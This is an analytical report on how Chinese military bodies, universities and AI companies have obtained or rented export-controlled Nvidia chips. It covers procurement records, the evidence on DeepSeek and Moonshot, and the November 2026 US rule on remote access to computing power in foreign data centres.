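Whether a restricted chip could have reached China legally without a licence depends largely on its model. Nvidia could sell A100s to Chinese customers until the autumn of 2022 and A800s until October 2023, so one of these chips sold in 2026 may be second-hand or come from old stock. Reuters found ten Chinese institutions that acquired newly restricted chips in the winter of 2023–24, but it could not determine whether the sellers had stockpiled them before the rules changed, according to The Straits Times' *China acquired recently banned Nvidia chips in Super Micro and Dell servers*. An H200 cannot come from stock that predates the controls, because it came onto the market after them, and suppliers have always needed a licence to send it to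 China.

The age of a chip is a weaker defence for an institution on the Entity List, because the EAR can require a licence to resell a chip to a listed buyer inside China even if the chip entered the country lawfully.

### What the military has asked for

The largest study of military buyers is *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls* (Costello, 2026), from WireScreen, a company that maps Chinese businesses from corporate records. The study analysed more than 3,800 military and government procurement records and traced a network of 374 companies, which includes defence universities, state-owned enterprises, commercial middlemen and shell companies. The Wire China reports that the records run from 2019 to 2025, and that units and academies of the People's Liberation Army (PLA) asked for specific chip models 540 times. Nearly half of these requests were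 for A100s or A800s.

The figure of 540 counts requests, not chips, and some of the requests may predate the controls. The Wire China adds that the records do not show whether controlled chips reached the military. Costello concludes that the controls caused shortages but did not stop military access. The tenders alone cannot support that conclusion, but a January 2024 Reuters report does. It found that Chinese military bodies had bought small batches of restricted Nvidia chips over the previous year, according to The Straits Times' *China’s military and government acquire Nvidia chips despite US ban*.

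Two of WireScreen's cases show how hard it is to confirm that a buyer received restricted chips. In late 2022 a signals-intelligence unit in Nanjing awarded a $354,000 construction contract that also required the contractor to supply four Nvidia workstations, which do not necessarily contain controlled chips. The same year Sitonholy, then an "elite partner" of Nvidia, won a contract worth about $117,000 to supply processors to a PLA unit in Guangdong, but no record shows whether it delivered them. The US Commerce Department sanctioned Sitonholy in 2024 for acquiring American goods to support the PLA's modernisation, and Nvidia says it has done no business with the company for several years.

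Costello also found that military buyers came to rely more on middlemen and rented computing, and that procurement records often disguised American chips by describing the servers that contained them as Chinese. A search for Nvidia's name would miss some of these purchases. Suppliers may have hidden the chips' origin because Beijing wants public bodies to buy Chinese hardware, and not necessarily to deceive American investigators.

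### What universities and government institutes have bought

C4ADS found 56 restricted chips in contracts dated between 1 July 2025 and 15 January 2026. They cost about $1.7 million, or roughly $30,000 each. In one example from C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips*, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry, awarded a contract for four A100s. In another, Shanghai Maritime University had only published a tender, for two A800s and ten gaming cards. Buyers often included restricted chips in large orders for many products, and regional resellers without a licence to sell Nvidia products often handled the sale.

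CAICT's contract is the clearest sign of how close these buyers can be to the central government. The ministry may not have approved it, but CAICT, a state institute, evidently saw no need to hide an order for chips that the United States had restricted three years earlier.

WireScreen's *Deep Learning* (2026) examines 54 procurement records from Tsinghua University in Beijing, dated November 2025 to May 2026. The university awarded contracts for A100s, H100s and RTX 5090 gaming cards to both established companies and new ones. Tom's Hardware reports that Tsinghua had already acquired about 80 A100s between the 2022 ban and January 2024.

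A Bloomberg review, carried in The Straits Times as *Nvidia’s AI chips sought by Chinese labs with ties to military*, identified at least seven universities that work with the military and were seeking access to H200s. Bloomberg counted a university as working with the military if, for example, it did joint research with the PLA, but not if it had only hosted a visit or a recruitment event. More than 25 such universities and laboratories were using or seeking older Nvidia chips. The records for these older chips went back to 2011, so many of the purchases may have been legal at the time. Bloomberg found no evidence that any of the universities had violated the controls, and could not tell whether the seven had obtained H200s.

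Reuters later found that one of the seven, Northwestern Polytechnical University, had completed a purchase of two H200s for its management school in October 2026. The university does research on military aircraft and missiles and has been on the Entity List since 2001. The table lists this purchase with other examples from The Straits Times, C4ADS and NDTV's *How China Is Already Using Nvidia's Powerful H200 AI Chips* (2025), which carries an earlier Reuters review.

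| Buyer | Date | Chips | Price (yuan) | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northwestern Polytechnical University | October 2026 | 2 H200s | 874,700 | Purchase |
| Shenzhen University | September 2026 | 3 H100s | 769,800 | Purchase |
| Wuhan University of Technology | June 2026 | Server with an H100 | 355,000 | Purchase |
| Beihang University | April 2026 | 4 A800s | 489,000 | Purchase |
| CAICT | July 2025 to January 2026 | 4 A100s | Not given | Contract awarded |
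| PLA Air Force Medical University | August 2025 | 8 H200s | Not given | Tender |
| Company owned by Binhai county | July 2025 | 384 H200s | Not given | Tender |
| Urumqi Jiangsuan, data-centre project | June 2025 | More than 8,000 H200s | Not given | Tender |

The largest orders in the table are the least certain, because there is no evidence that anyone filled them. Each completed purchase was for a few chips.

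Northwestern Polytechnical's purchase is the strongest evidence of a breach. If someone smuggled the two H200s into China, the export was illegal. If the chips entered under a licence, reselling them to a blacklisted university would have required a second licence, which BIS normally refuses. The university would find it hard to claim ignorance after 25 years on the list, although the records do not show what it asked its little-known supplier, Shaanxi Bosuan.

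The university also rents computing power from Chinese suppliers. In January 2026 its cybersecurity school awarded two contracts, each for seven months' access to eight H200s at about 441,000 yuan. The management school later paid roughly the same amount to buy one H200. Renting is so much cheaper for a short project that purchases probably account for a small part of what such universities use. The records show little about where the rented chips were.

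Scientific papers can prove that chips were used, which tenders do not. According to NDTV, Reuters found a November 2025 paper in which researchers from Tsinghua, two other universities and the state-backed Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory reported training a model on four H200s. But the researchers could have used machines in another country.

### Nvidia's objection about size

Nvidia answers these findings by pointing to the quantities. A spokesperson told The Wire China that it was "silly" to suggest that the PLA relies on "a few dozen second-hand GPUs", since China had more than enough domestic chips for all its military applications. (A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the kind of chip Nvidia sells for AI.)

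Nvidia is right that the records contain few chips. The 56 chips in C4ADS's study are less than one ten-thousandth of the 660,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimates smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025. Even if C4ADS had missed 99 chips for every one it found, universities would account for less than 1 per cent of the total. If Epoch AI's estimate is even roughly correct, most smuggled chips must have gone to buyers who do not publish tenders.

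The procurement studies show that public institutions, including some that Washington has singled out by name, will order restricted chips openly, but they are weaker evidence of how many chips these institutions obtain. A small total of recorded orders could mean that the institutions need few chips, cannot find more, or obtain the rest in ways that leave no public record.

Small numbers of chips can also matter for military work. Michael Deng, an analyst at Bloomberg Economics, said in The Straits Times that a server with eight chips is far too small to train a leading model, but is enough to adapt one of China's freely available models for cyber operations or developing autonomous weapons. US rules reflect a similar concern by excluding military users whatever the size of the order.

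Nvidia's claim about domestic chips is harder to reconcile with the tenders. If Chinese chips met every military need, PLA academies would have little reason to pay middlemen for American ones. Ryan Fedasiuk, a former State Department official now at the American Enterprise Institute, told Bloomberg that the academies ask for Nvidia's chips because they are better and because Huawei does not make enough alternatives. Many researchers have also written their software for Nvidia's chips, and a laboratory that needs one server may not want to rewrite it. That would explain the small orders even if the PLA does not depend on American technology.

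### The allegations against DeepSeek

DeepSeek became known worldwide in January 2025 for a model that it said it had trained on 2,048 H800s, chips that Nvidia could lawfully sell to China until October 2023. In *Deeper Questions Raised by DeepSeek* (2025), University of Virginia researchers could not confirm the number. They calculated that DeepSeek's methods could have achieved the reported efficiency on that hardware, and said they had no technical evidence that the company had got around the controls.

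The more serious allegation is that DeepSeek was using several thousand of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200 and B300, to develop its next model. The Information reported this in late 2025, citing six people with knowledge of the matter. They said the chips first went to data centres in countries that were allowed to buy them, and that smugglers then took the servers apart and brought the pieces into China.

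In February 2026 a senior Trump administration official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on Blackwell chips, probably at its data centre in Inner Mongolia. The official would not say how the government knew this or how DeepSeek had obtained the chips, according to *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* in The Telegraph India. The official's account supports The Information's, but both rely on undisclosed sources, which could overlap.

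According to PhoneArena's *Is China's DeepSeek using smuggled GPUs to train its next-gen AI model?* (2025), DeepSeek denied using Blackwells and said it was training the new model on H800s and Huawei's Ascend 910C chips. DeepSeek did not respond when Reuters asked about the official's claim two months later.

The first published technical evidence appeared on 12 November 2026. In Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, the former OpenAI researcher Will DePue examines the weights that several Chinese companies have released. Before training, a developer sets a model's weights to random values generated from a number called a seed. The arrangement of these values depends on how many processor cores the chip has, and training leaves some of them almost unchanged. DePue recovered traces of the original values and searched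 about 6 trillion combinations of seeds and layouts for ones that would reproduce them.

Both versions of DeepSeek's V4 model, released in April 2026, matched Blackwell chips. V4-Flash matched the B200 or B300, which have 148 cores, and V4-Pro matched the GB200 or GB300, which have 152. DeepSeek's earlier V3 matched the older Hopper generation, which includes the H800, H100 and H200. Models from Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group also went from matching Hopper to matching Blackwell in 2026.

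The matches are very unlikely to be accidental. In a search this large, the best chance match should be about 8 standard deviations above the noise, but the best match for each of the six Blackwell models was at least 49 standard deviations above it. The method also gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware. Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI* reports that in a physical test, a B300 reproduced 461 of 469 selected rows of V4-Flash's weights, 445 of them exactly, and an H100 could not. Soha adds that DePue has not named the researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic who he says checked the work, and that no outside group has fully repeated the physical tests.

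If the analysis is right, DeepSeek's denial was at best incomplete. The company could have started the models on Blackwells and trained them on other chips, but it would have had little reason to do so. Its use of Huawei chips does not settle whether it trained the models on Blackwells. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly told investors in remarks leaked in July 2026 that the company had about 16,000 Huawei processors. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Tech Buzz China and Cunningham, 2026) estimates that these could serve DeepSeek's users and handle much of the later stages of training, but it found no proof that Huawei chips had done the initial and most demanding stage.

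The estimated number of chips used in training is also broadly consistent with the number allegedly smuggled. DePue estimates, with wide margins of error, that training V4-Flash took 1,000 to 1,500 Blackwells and V4-Pro 2,000 to 2,500. PhoneArena puts the allegedly smuggled stock at 2,000 to 2,300 B100s and B200s. Those chips could account for V4-Flash but not for V4-Pro, whose traces match a different Blackwell product, so DeepSeek would have needed other chips as well.

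None of this shows where the chips were, so the case for a breach still rests on unnamed sources. If DeepSeek used them in a foreign data centre that had obtained them lawfully, it may have broken no rule in force at the time. If they were in Inner Mongolia, somebody almost certainly broke the law, because Nvidia has never had permission to sell Blackwells to China and nobody has reported a licence for them. DeepSeek could hardly have believed that thousands of them had arrived lawfully.

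### Whether a large company has knowingly smuggled chips

No court has found that a large Chinese technology company knowingly took part in smuggling, and US prosecutors have not charged one. The public evidence does not support a claim as broad as that of Chris McGuire, the former National Security Council official, who said after the February report on DeepSeek that China's leading AI companies were "brazenly violating" the controls.

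Alibaba faces the most specific accusation. In May 2026, Bloomberg's sources said it was among the final customers for Super Micro servers that went through the Thai company OBON. Alibaba denied having business ties with Super Micro, OBON or the brokers in the indictment, and said its data centres had never used banned Nvidia chips, according to AsiaOne's *US suspects Nvidia chips smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand, Bloomberg News reports*.

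The analysis of model weights only weakly supports Alibaba. Unemployment Labs found that the newest Alibaba and Tencent models it could analyze matched Hopper chips. This is consistent with the companies still using H800s they bought lawfully, but smuggled H100s would leave the same traces. The method also works only on models with published weights, and cannot detect chips that a company uses for other purposes.

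The American case against Benlin Yuan and Fanyue Gong could come closer to establishing a direct link if prosecutors prove that employees of a Chinese AI company took part on its behalf.

The best documentary evidence of Blackwell chips inside China concerns much less prominent companies. Shanghai Shuoyao borrowed against a rack of 72 chips. The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* reports that a second company at the same site, Shanghai Kezhan, described a GB200 server there when it borrowed 90 million yuan in late 2025. A local government agency owned the lender. A public body therefore seems to have been willing to finance equipment that nobody could lawfully have sent to China without a US licence. Neither filing identifies the importer or who used the computing power.

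The lack of proof against larger companies is only weak evidence that they comply, because American investigators can do little inside China. A careful company could also buy computing power from an operator like Shuoyao without owning a restricted chip.

### What each actor has to lose

Chinese buyers face very different costs if Washington catches them. The table compares what each stands to lose with the evidence against it.

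| Actor | What it could lose | Strongest evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Large technology companies | Foreign business, access to American investors, chip licences | Unnamed sources accuse Alibaba, which denies it |
| AI start-ups | Rented chips abroad, foreign funding, possible chip licences | Traces of Blackwells in released models, with the location unknown |
| Small data-centre operators | Little, unless they have business abroad | Blackwell hardware pledged for loans in Shanghai |
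| Universities not on the Entity List | Foreign equipment and research ties | Requests for and use of older Nvidia chips |
| Universities on the Entity List | Very little more | Purchase of two H200s by Northwestern Polytechnical |
| Military bodies | No lawful supply to lose | Tenders and reports of small purchases |
| Ministries and their institutes | American equipment and software, if listed | CAICT's contract for four A100s |

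Alibaba has the most to lose from violating export controls, because its shares trade in New York, it sells cloud services abroad, and the US government has licensed sales of advanced chips to it and to Tencent. Being caught could easily cost it more than a few thousand smuggled servers are worth. It therefore has a strong reason to comply, or at least to act through suppliers so that it isn't directly involved in any violation.

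Northwestern Polytechnical, by contrast, has little left to lose by buying restricted chips. It has been on the Entity List for about 25 years, and since 2019 BIS has refused licences for it in most circumstances. The US government has few further penalties to threaten it with, other than prosecuting individuals who travel abroad. But this cannot explain all of these purchases, because only six of the universities in Bloomberg's review that used or sought older chips were on the list. Many of the others probably saw little risk in buying a few chips from a Chinese dealer, since the sale was legal in China.

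The evidence also makes universities look worse than companies because universities have to publish their tenders, while private companies can buy the same chips without any public record. The number of known cases therefore doesn't show that universities break the rules more often.

AI start-ups could once ignore accusations of breaking export controls, but these may become expensive as the companies prepare to sell shares, because listed companies have to disclose legal risks to investors. DeepSeek had no outside institutional investors until July 2026, and US officials were considering whether to let it buy H200s. American officials accuse Moonshot AI of buying Blackwell systems as well as renting them abroad. Moonshot was valued at $35 billion in its latest funding round and was discussing another before a stock-market listing, according to Tech Buzz China and Cunningham.

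## Renting chips in other countries

A Chinese company can use Nvidia chips without importing them by renting a server in Malaysia or Singapore, sending its data there over the internet and downloading the results. For years, Chinese AI developers used chips this way that nobody could lawfully ship to them. A US rule of November 2026 now requires licences for large rentals, and its introduction implies that some earlier rentals were already illegal.

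### Why renting was lawful

BIS advised in a January 2009 opinion that renting out computing power falls outside the EAR, and confirmed this in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Both opinions predate the training of large AI models on rented chips, but BIS left them in place when it restricted those chips in 2022.

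The chips still had to reach the data centre lawfully. After November 2023, a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary needed a licence to buy them, but a Malaysian-owned company could buy them and rent them to the same Chinese company. Legality therefore depended mainly on who owned the chips, even though the Chinese company got much the same computing power either way.

For a year, even the rule on ownership was uncertain. In January 2025 the Biden administration's worldwide framework moved the licence requirement for the most powerful chips to a different section of the EAR. When BIS announced that May that it would not enforce the framework, some exporters wondered whether the older requirement had lapsed too. On 31 May 2026, BIS stated in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that it had not. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced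 Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) attributes the confusion to the way BIS had suspended the framework. Some suppliers that sold to foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies during that year may therefore have misread the rules, although BIS considers that they needed licences throughout.

### How much Chinese companies rent

Much of the renting takes place in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. Large Chinese technology companies lease about 65 per cent of the state's data-centre capacity, according to an S&P Global report cited by The Korea Times. Alibaba's cloud business has three data centres there and three more around Kuala Lumpur, and ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, also uses capacity in Johor, according to UA.News' *US tightens oversight of remote access to AI chips*. Senator Maria Cantwell has cited press reports that Alibaba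 and ByteDance trained AI models on advanced Nvidia chips in overseas data centres (MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*).

The 65 per cent figure covers data centres of every kind, many of which don't need controlled chips. The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026) cites industry sources who say that Malaysian data centres also run ordinary cloud services for social media and online shopping. Some Chinese companies would have expanded there even without export controls. Asia Financial's *China May be Hit by Malaysia's Move to Slow Data Centre Growth* traces the expansion to 2021, a year before the first controls on AI chips, when a Chinese government plan urged data-centre operators to go abroad.

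In October 2026 the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, expected rented computing power to make up about 24 per cent of China's total by the end of the year and 31 per cent by the end of 2027, UA.News reports. About three quarters of the rented capacity was in Southeast Asia, so the region would supply roughly 18 per cent of China's computing power in 2026.

The institute expected smuggled chips to supply another 7 per cent by the end of 2027, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026). Renting would then provide more than four times as much computing power as smuggling. Smuggled chips would make up about 10 per cent of the computing power that was not rented (7 ÷ 69), far below Epoch AI's median estimate of 35 per cent for the end of 2025. Growth in Chinese chip production and lawful imports could explain part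 of the difference, but the two organisations may also disagree about how much smuggling there has been.

These forecasts predate the new rule, so they are most useful for estimating how much computing power Chinese companies could lose if they and their suppliers obey it.

### The 12 million threshold

Under the new control, a supplier needs a licence to send controlled AI chips to a foreign data centre if it knows that the centre gives, or will give, Chinese companies access to more than 12 million "aggregate TPP". Aggregate TPP is the total processing performance of all the chips added together. The number of chips a data centre can rent out before it crosses the threshold is therefore

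number of chips = 12,000,000 ÷ TPP of one chip

| Chip | TPP | Most chips within the threshold | Full eight-chip servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 757 | 94 |
| B200 | About 36,000 | 333 | 41 |
| B300 | About 54,000 | 222 | 27 |

This explains why press reports give different figures for the limit. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) repeats TechCrunch's estimate of about 750 H100s or H200s, while VOA reports about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips, a figure consistent with the B200.

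Leading AI developers need much more than this. DeepSeek said it trained its best-known model on 2,048 H800s. Each has about the same TPP as an H100, so together they have about 32 million, 2.7 times the threshold. A company that stayed within the limit could still train such a model, but it would take nearly three times as long. WilmerHale notes that the threshold is also less than half the amount that the Biden administration's framework would have let companies export without a licence as a low-volume order.

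Operators cannot avoid the threshold by dividing a large cluster between two buildings, because the rule adds up the capacity of "linked data centers". Holland & Knight describe these as separate sites networked to work as a single pool. The rule also appears to add up the capacity of all Chinese customers at the same centre, so ten customers with 100 H100s each would together count as 15.8 million towards the threshold.

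But the total is calculated for each data centre or linked group, not for each customer. A Chinese company could apparently rent 700 H100s from each of several unconnected operators without taking any of them over the threshold. This wouldn't help much with training one large model, because the chips must exchange data constantly, and connecting them could make the sites "linked". It would work better for inference, since each server can answer users' questions separately.

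### Customer checks and the exemption

A supplier has to find out how a foreign data centre checks its customers, including whether it looks for direct or indirect Chinese ownership or control. If the data centre will not or cannot provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knew about the prohibited use, unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping. A shell company registered in Singapore but controlled by someone in China therefore does not protect the supplier. The rule also covers some cases in which a non-Chinese customer trains models for a Chinese company.

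According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), suppliers that need no licence themselves must still warn recipients that renting more than the threshold to Chinese companies later will require one. An operator that had received this warning could hardly claim that it did not know the rule.

The main exemption is for "commercial recommender systems", which rank or suggest products and content. ByteDance could use it to rent chips abroad to choose which videos to show TikTok users, provided the supplier reports the arrangement to BIS. The exemption excludes systems that generate text, images, audio, video or software, so it would not cover a chatbot. It also requires the customer to use the computing power only for the recommender system. This could be difficult to verify, because the same chips can train a chatbot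 at other times.

### Licences for five countries

The rule's separate licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil applies however the buyer plans to use the chips. BIS reviews applications case by case and, according to the National Law Review, considers how well the country controls its own exports and cooperates with BIS. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries. Legal 500 reports that BIS is pursuing import restrictions and other penalties for countries that evade the rule.

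The exemption for American companies applies only if their suppliers report the shipments every month. WilmerHale points out that the separate control on rentals has no exception for data centres run by American companies. Microsoft could therefore receive chips for a data centre in Johor without a country licence, but it would need a licence under the rental control to rent more than 12 million TPP there to Alibaba.

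Neither requirement covers data centres inside the United States, since their chips never leave the country. The Business Times notes that Chinese companies can continue to use these data centres. They may be the largest lawful alternative for companies that lose capacity in Southeast Asia, although a Chinese developer might hesitate to train its best model where American authorities can most easily obtain records or cut off access.

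### The deadline for existing data centres

The rule took effect on publication, on 19 November 2026, according to Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026). Shipments already on their way could continue under the old rules if they arrived within 30 days. Data centres that already provided large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until about 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.

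The consequences of missing that deadline are unclear. A&O Shearman says that a data centre without a licence would "face future export restrictions", which suggests that BIS would mainly respond by restricting later shipments of chips. That would matter more to an operator that plans to expand than to one whose data centre is already full. WilmerHale adds that the rule does not specify which prohibition the licence would lift, or how much computing power is "significant" enough to trigger the deadline. BIS could rely on its view that a switch to a prohibited use is a new transfer, but an operator that kept serving the same Chinese customer could argue that the use had not changed.

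### What "for an entity" means

The legality of some past rentals is in dispute because of how BIS now interprets its November 2023 control on chips exported "for an entity" headquartered in China. BIS says the control always covered indirect purchases and the remote use of more than half of a data centre's computing power. On a narrower reading, it applies only when a Chinese company receives or owns the chips.

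On this reading, the older control and the new threshold cover different rentals. The table shows how both apply to three imaginary data centres, assuming that a single Chinese company is the customer and that the supplier knew of the arrangement when it shipped the chips.

| H100s in the data centre | H100s rented by the Chinese company | Share | TPP rented | Licence under the 2023 control, on BIS's reading | Licence under the new threshold |
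|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 600 | 60% | 9.5 million | Yes | No |
| 10,000 | 2,000 | 20% | 31.7 million | No | Yes |
| 10,000 | 6,000 | 60% | 95.0 million | Yes | Yes |

BIS's reading has some support in ordinary language. If a Malaysian company orders 10,000 chips because a Chinese customer has agreed to rent all of them and paid a large deposit, it is natural to say that the company bought the chips for that customer. Without this reading, a Chinese company could avoid the 2023 control by having someone else place the order.

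The rule's history is evidence against the claim that it always had this meaning. BIS's opinions of 2009 and 2014 put rented computing outside the EAR, and the 50 per cent test appears in the introduction to the new rule, not in the wording of the old control. The May 2026 guidance was meant to explain the old control, but it did not mention rental customers. It even allowed genuine data-centre operators who otherwise followed the EAR to keep using their chips until further notice. When BIS wanted information about remote users, it asked for it explicitly. The Federal Register notice of January 2026 requires companies applying to export chips such as the H200 to list their remote users headquartered in China.

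Congress also seems to have assumed that it needed a new law. The Remote Access Security Act, which BIS supported, passed the House of Representatives in January 2026, VOA reports, but has not become law. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) says that the earlier rules "arguably" did not prevent remote access. The Straits Times' *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* goes further and says that data centres could legally serve Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent until the new rule.

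Nvidia may have anticipated the 50 per cent test. Before the rule came out, it had reportedly told data-centre customers to rent no more than 49 per cent of their capacity to Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*. The figure is so close to BIS's limit that it may not be a coincidence. Nvidia may have learnt how officials read the control, or its lawyers may have reached a similar view. Smaller suppliers may have had no such warning.

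The dispute matters most to those who sold or installed the chips, because they needed the licence. BIS advises suppliers to disclose past violations. Those who do usually get a lighter penalty, but they would also be conceding an interpretation that a court might reject.

It also affects the number of past breaches. Chinese companies lease well over half of Johor's capacity, so Chinese customers must hold a majority in at least some of its data centres. BIS's wording refers to one company as the main user, and it is unclear whether two Chinese customers that each use 40 per cent of a data centre would count. If they do, BIS could reclassify a lot of ordinary business as illegal without new evidence about what the companies did.

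### Moonshot's chips in Thailand

On 22 July 2026 the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of copying an American model. He also said that it had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and had used others in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models", according to The Straits Times' *White House accuses China’s Moonshot of stealing Anthropic AI*. The Chinese embassy in Washington called the accusations groundless and said that China respects intellectual property, according to MGR Online's *รู้จัก Moonshot AI สตาร์ทอัปที่จีนถูกสหรัฐฯ กล่าวหา แอบใช้ไทยเป็นฐานฝึก AI ขโมยเทคโนโลยี* (2026). This response addresses the alleged copying more directly than the chips.

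Kratsios's two claims about chips have different legal consequences. The GB300 came onto the market after November 2023, so anyone who sold one to Moonshot needed a licence, wherever the server was. If Moonshot acquired GB300 servers and nobody had a licence, the sale broke US export controls.

Moonshot's use of servers in Thailand was not necessarily a breach. If a Thai company had bought the servers for its own business and Moonshot rented less than half of the computing power, the arrangement was lawful even on BIS's reading. If Moonshot rented more than half, it would be a breach on that reading but probably lawful on the older one. The government's case would be stronger if Moonshot had asked the Thai company to buy the servers for it. Kratsios did not say who owned the servers or how much of the data centre Moonshot used. The published facts do not show whether this was evasion or an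 ordinary rental, although MGR Online describes it as deliberate evasion of American restrictions.

Unemployment Labs' analysis of model weights supports the claim that Moonshot used chips of the GB300's generation, but not the claim about where the chips were.

In July 2025, Kratsios had played down this risk, saying that large training runs in foreign data centres were "actually pretty easy to flag" and that checks on customers would keep bad actors out (Combs 2025, *AI chip smuggling 'gets more airtime than it should'*). If his later claim is true, the checks did not stop Moonshot. The Thai operator may not have realised who its customer was, or it may have known and seen no rule against the rental.

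### How companies have responded

Moonshot reportedly abandoned a $150 million agreement to rent B300 chips in Indonesia, which is the clearest early sign of how Chinese companies will respond to the rule. The Information reported the decision on the day the rule took effect, according to The Jakarta Post's *Chinese AI firm Moonshot reportedly scraps $150m chip deal in Indonesia* (2026). The data centre was due to begin operating as early as 2027.

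The cluster was almost certainly above the threshold. The limit allows 27 servers with eight B300s each, which would cost about $14 million at the US list price of a little over $500,000 per server. That is less than a tenth of the value of the rental contract. Moonshot clearly wanted the chips, since it had agreed to pay about half of the price in advance, when 15 per cent is typical. Before the rule came out, Tom's Hardware reported that Moonshot had also discussed renting clusters of at least 8,000 chips in Europe, mainly for inference. A cluster of 8,000 B200s would be 24 times the threshold.

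The withdrawal fits the view that leading Chinese companies follow the rules as written. However, this is one case, and the account of it comes from two unnamed people. The project might have failed even if Moonshot had been willing to ignore the rule, because the Indonesian operator would have needed a licence to import the chips unless it belonged to an American company.

Nvidia has said it will apply the new rule worldwide, according to The Korea Times. Operators with large Chinese customers therefore risk losing Nvidia as a supplier as well as facing American penalties.

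Investors expected the rule to reduce rentals. The Standard's *US AI chip curbs threaten Southeast Asia data center boom, shares slump* (2026) reports that shares in two Malaysian companies that build data-centre infrastructure fell nearly 20 per cent the day after the announcement. Alibaba lost 5 per cent, while the Chinese chipmaker SMIC gained 7 per cent. AFP wrote in a December article carried by The Standard that the restrictions had "largely cut off" Chinese AI developers from newer chips. That was probably premature, because existing data centres could still apply for licences until February.

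### How host governments have responded

Malaysia has the most to lose, and its government has so far moved towards the American position. Since July 2025 it has required permits to export American AI chips or send them through the country. Those permits addressed smuggling but left companies free to import chips and rent them out inside Malaysia. Shortly before the new US rule, the trade minister said data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and electricity use, The Vanguard USA reported. These records could help show whether chips had left a data centre or whether it had an undeclared large customer.

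Malaysia has told data centres not to serve Megaspeed and the six companies blacklisted with it, but the instruction does not cover Chinese customers in general. The government still wants the industry to grow, and data centres and cloud computing made up 35 per cent of the investment it approved in the first nine months of 2026, according to The Straits Times.

Analysts at Kenanga Investment Bank expected demand in Malaysia to shift towards American customers and operators without links to China, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia’s data centres towards American giants* (2026). If they are right, Malaysian operators will have less reason to risk their chip supply for a Chinese customer.

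Singapore has been more cautious. Its ministries said they were studying the rule, talking to affected companies and asking Washington how Singaporean companies could keep "trusted access" to chips.

### What to look for after February 2027

If leading Chinese companies keep to the letter of the rules, data centres with large Chinese customers will apply for licences before the deadline or end the contracts. The customers will then look for other lawful sources. Some may move to data centres in the United States, keep separate chips abroad for recommender systems or rent small amounts from several unconnected operators. A cluster of contracts just below 12 million TPP would strongly support this view. Such contracts would undermine the purpose of the rule without breaking it, as purchases of H800s once did.

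Large rentals that continued without a licence would count against it, particularly if the customers had hidden their Chinese owners. So would generative AI work done under the exemption for recommender systems, or a single data centre described on paper as two unlinked ones. The strongest evidence against it would be a large company replacing its lost capacity with smuggled servers. A rise in grey-market prices after February would suggest that somebody was doing this, but the buyers could be start-ups or small cloud companies with less to lose abroad.

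The end of a rental is weaker evidence of compliance than what the customer does next, because the operator may have cancelled for fear of losing Nvidia as a supplier, regardless of what its Chinese customer wanted. Moonshot's withdrawal from Indonesia will look like compliance if it now applies for a licence or uses Chinese chips. If it rents a similar cluster through a company that conceals its ownership, it will appear only to have changed how it gets access to the chips.

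Licensing data would make these outcomes easier to tell apart, since a rental that continues under a licence is lawful. BIS does not normally publish individual decisions, though a House committee released figures on chip sales to China in 2026. Models that Chinese companies release later in 2027 may provide another check. If a model whose training began after the deadline has traces of Blackwell chips, its developer still had access to them. The developer could then be asked to name the data centre and the licence.

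## What Beijing forbids, permits and tolerates

When the United States began to license exports of H200s to China, the Chinese government kept most of the chips out of the country. Chinese companies wanted them and had American permission to buy them, so the episode tests whether companies obey Beijing even when doing so leaves them with less computing power. They mostly seem to have obeyed, which raises the question of why dealers in China can sell smuggled chips so openly.

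The Chinese government controls imports, and its own institutes and data centres buy chips. It also wants Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers to replace Nvidia, and it disputes Washington's right to control trade between China and other countries.

### From the H20 to the H200

Beijing's resistance began with the H20. After Washington said in July 2025 that it would allow sales again, Chinese regulators issued a summons over the chip (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). In September the internet regulator told large companies to stop ordering another lawful Nvidia chip, the RTX Pro 6000D. Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth of H20s in the quarter to October 2025 (Asianet Newsable, 2025, *Can Nvidia Really Reboot China Sales With Its H200 Export Pivot?*). China had imported almost $18 billion worth before the American halt that April. Official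 pressure may not explain the whole fall, since the first American licences arrived only in August and some buyers may have been waiting for a better chip.

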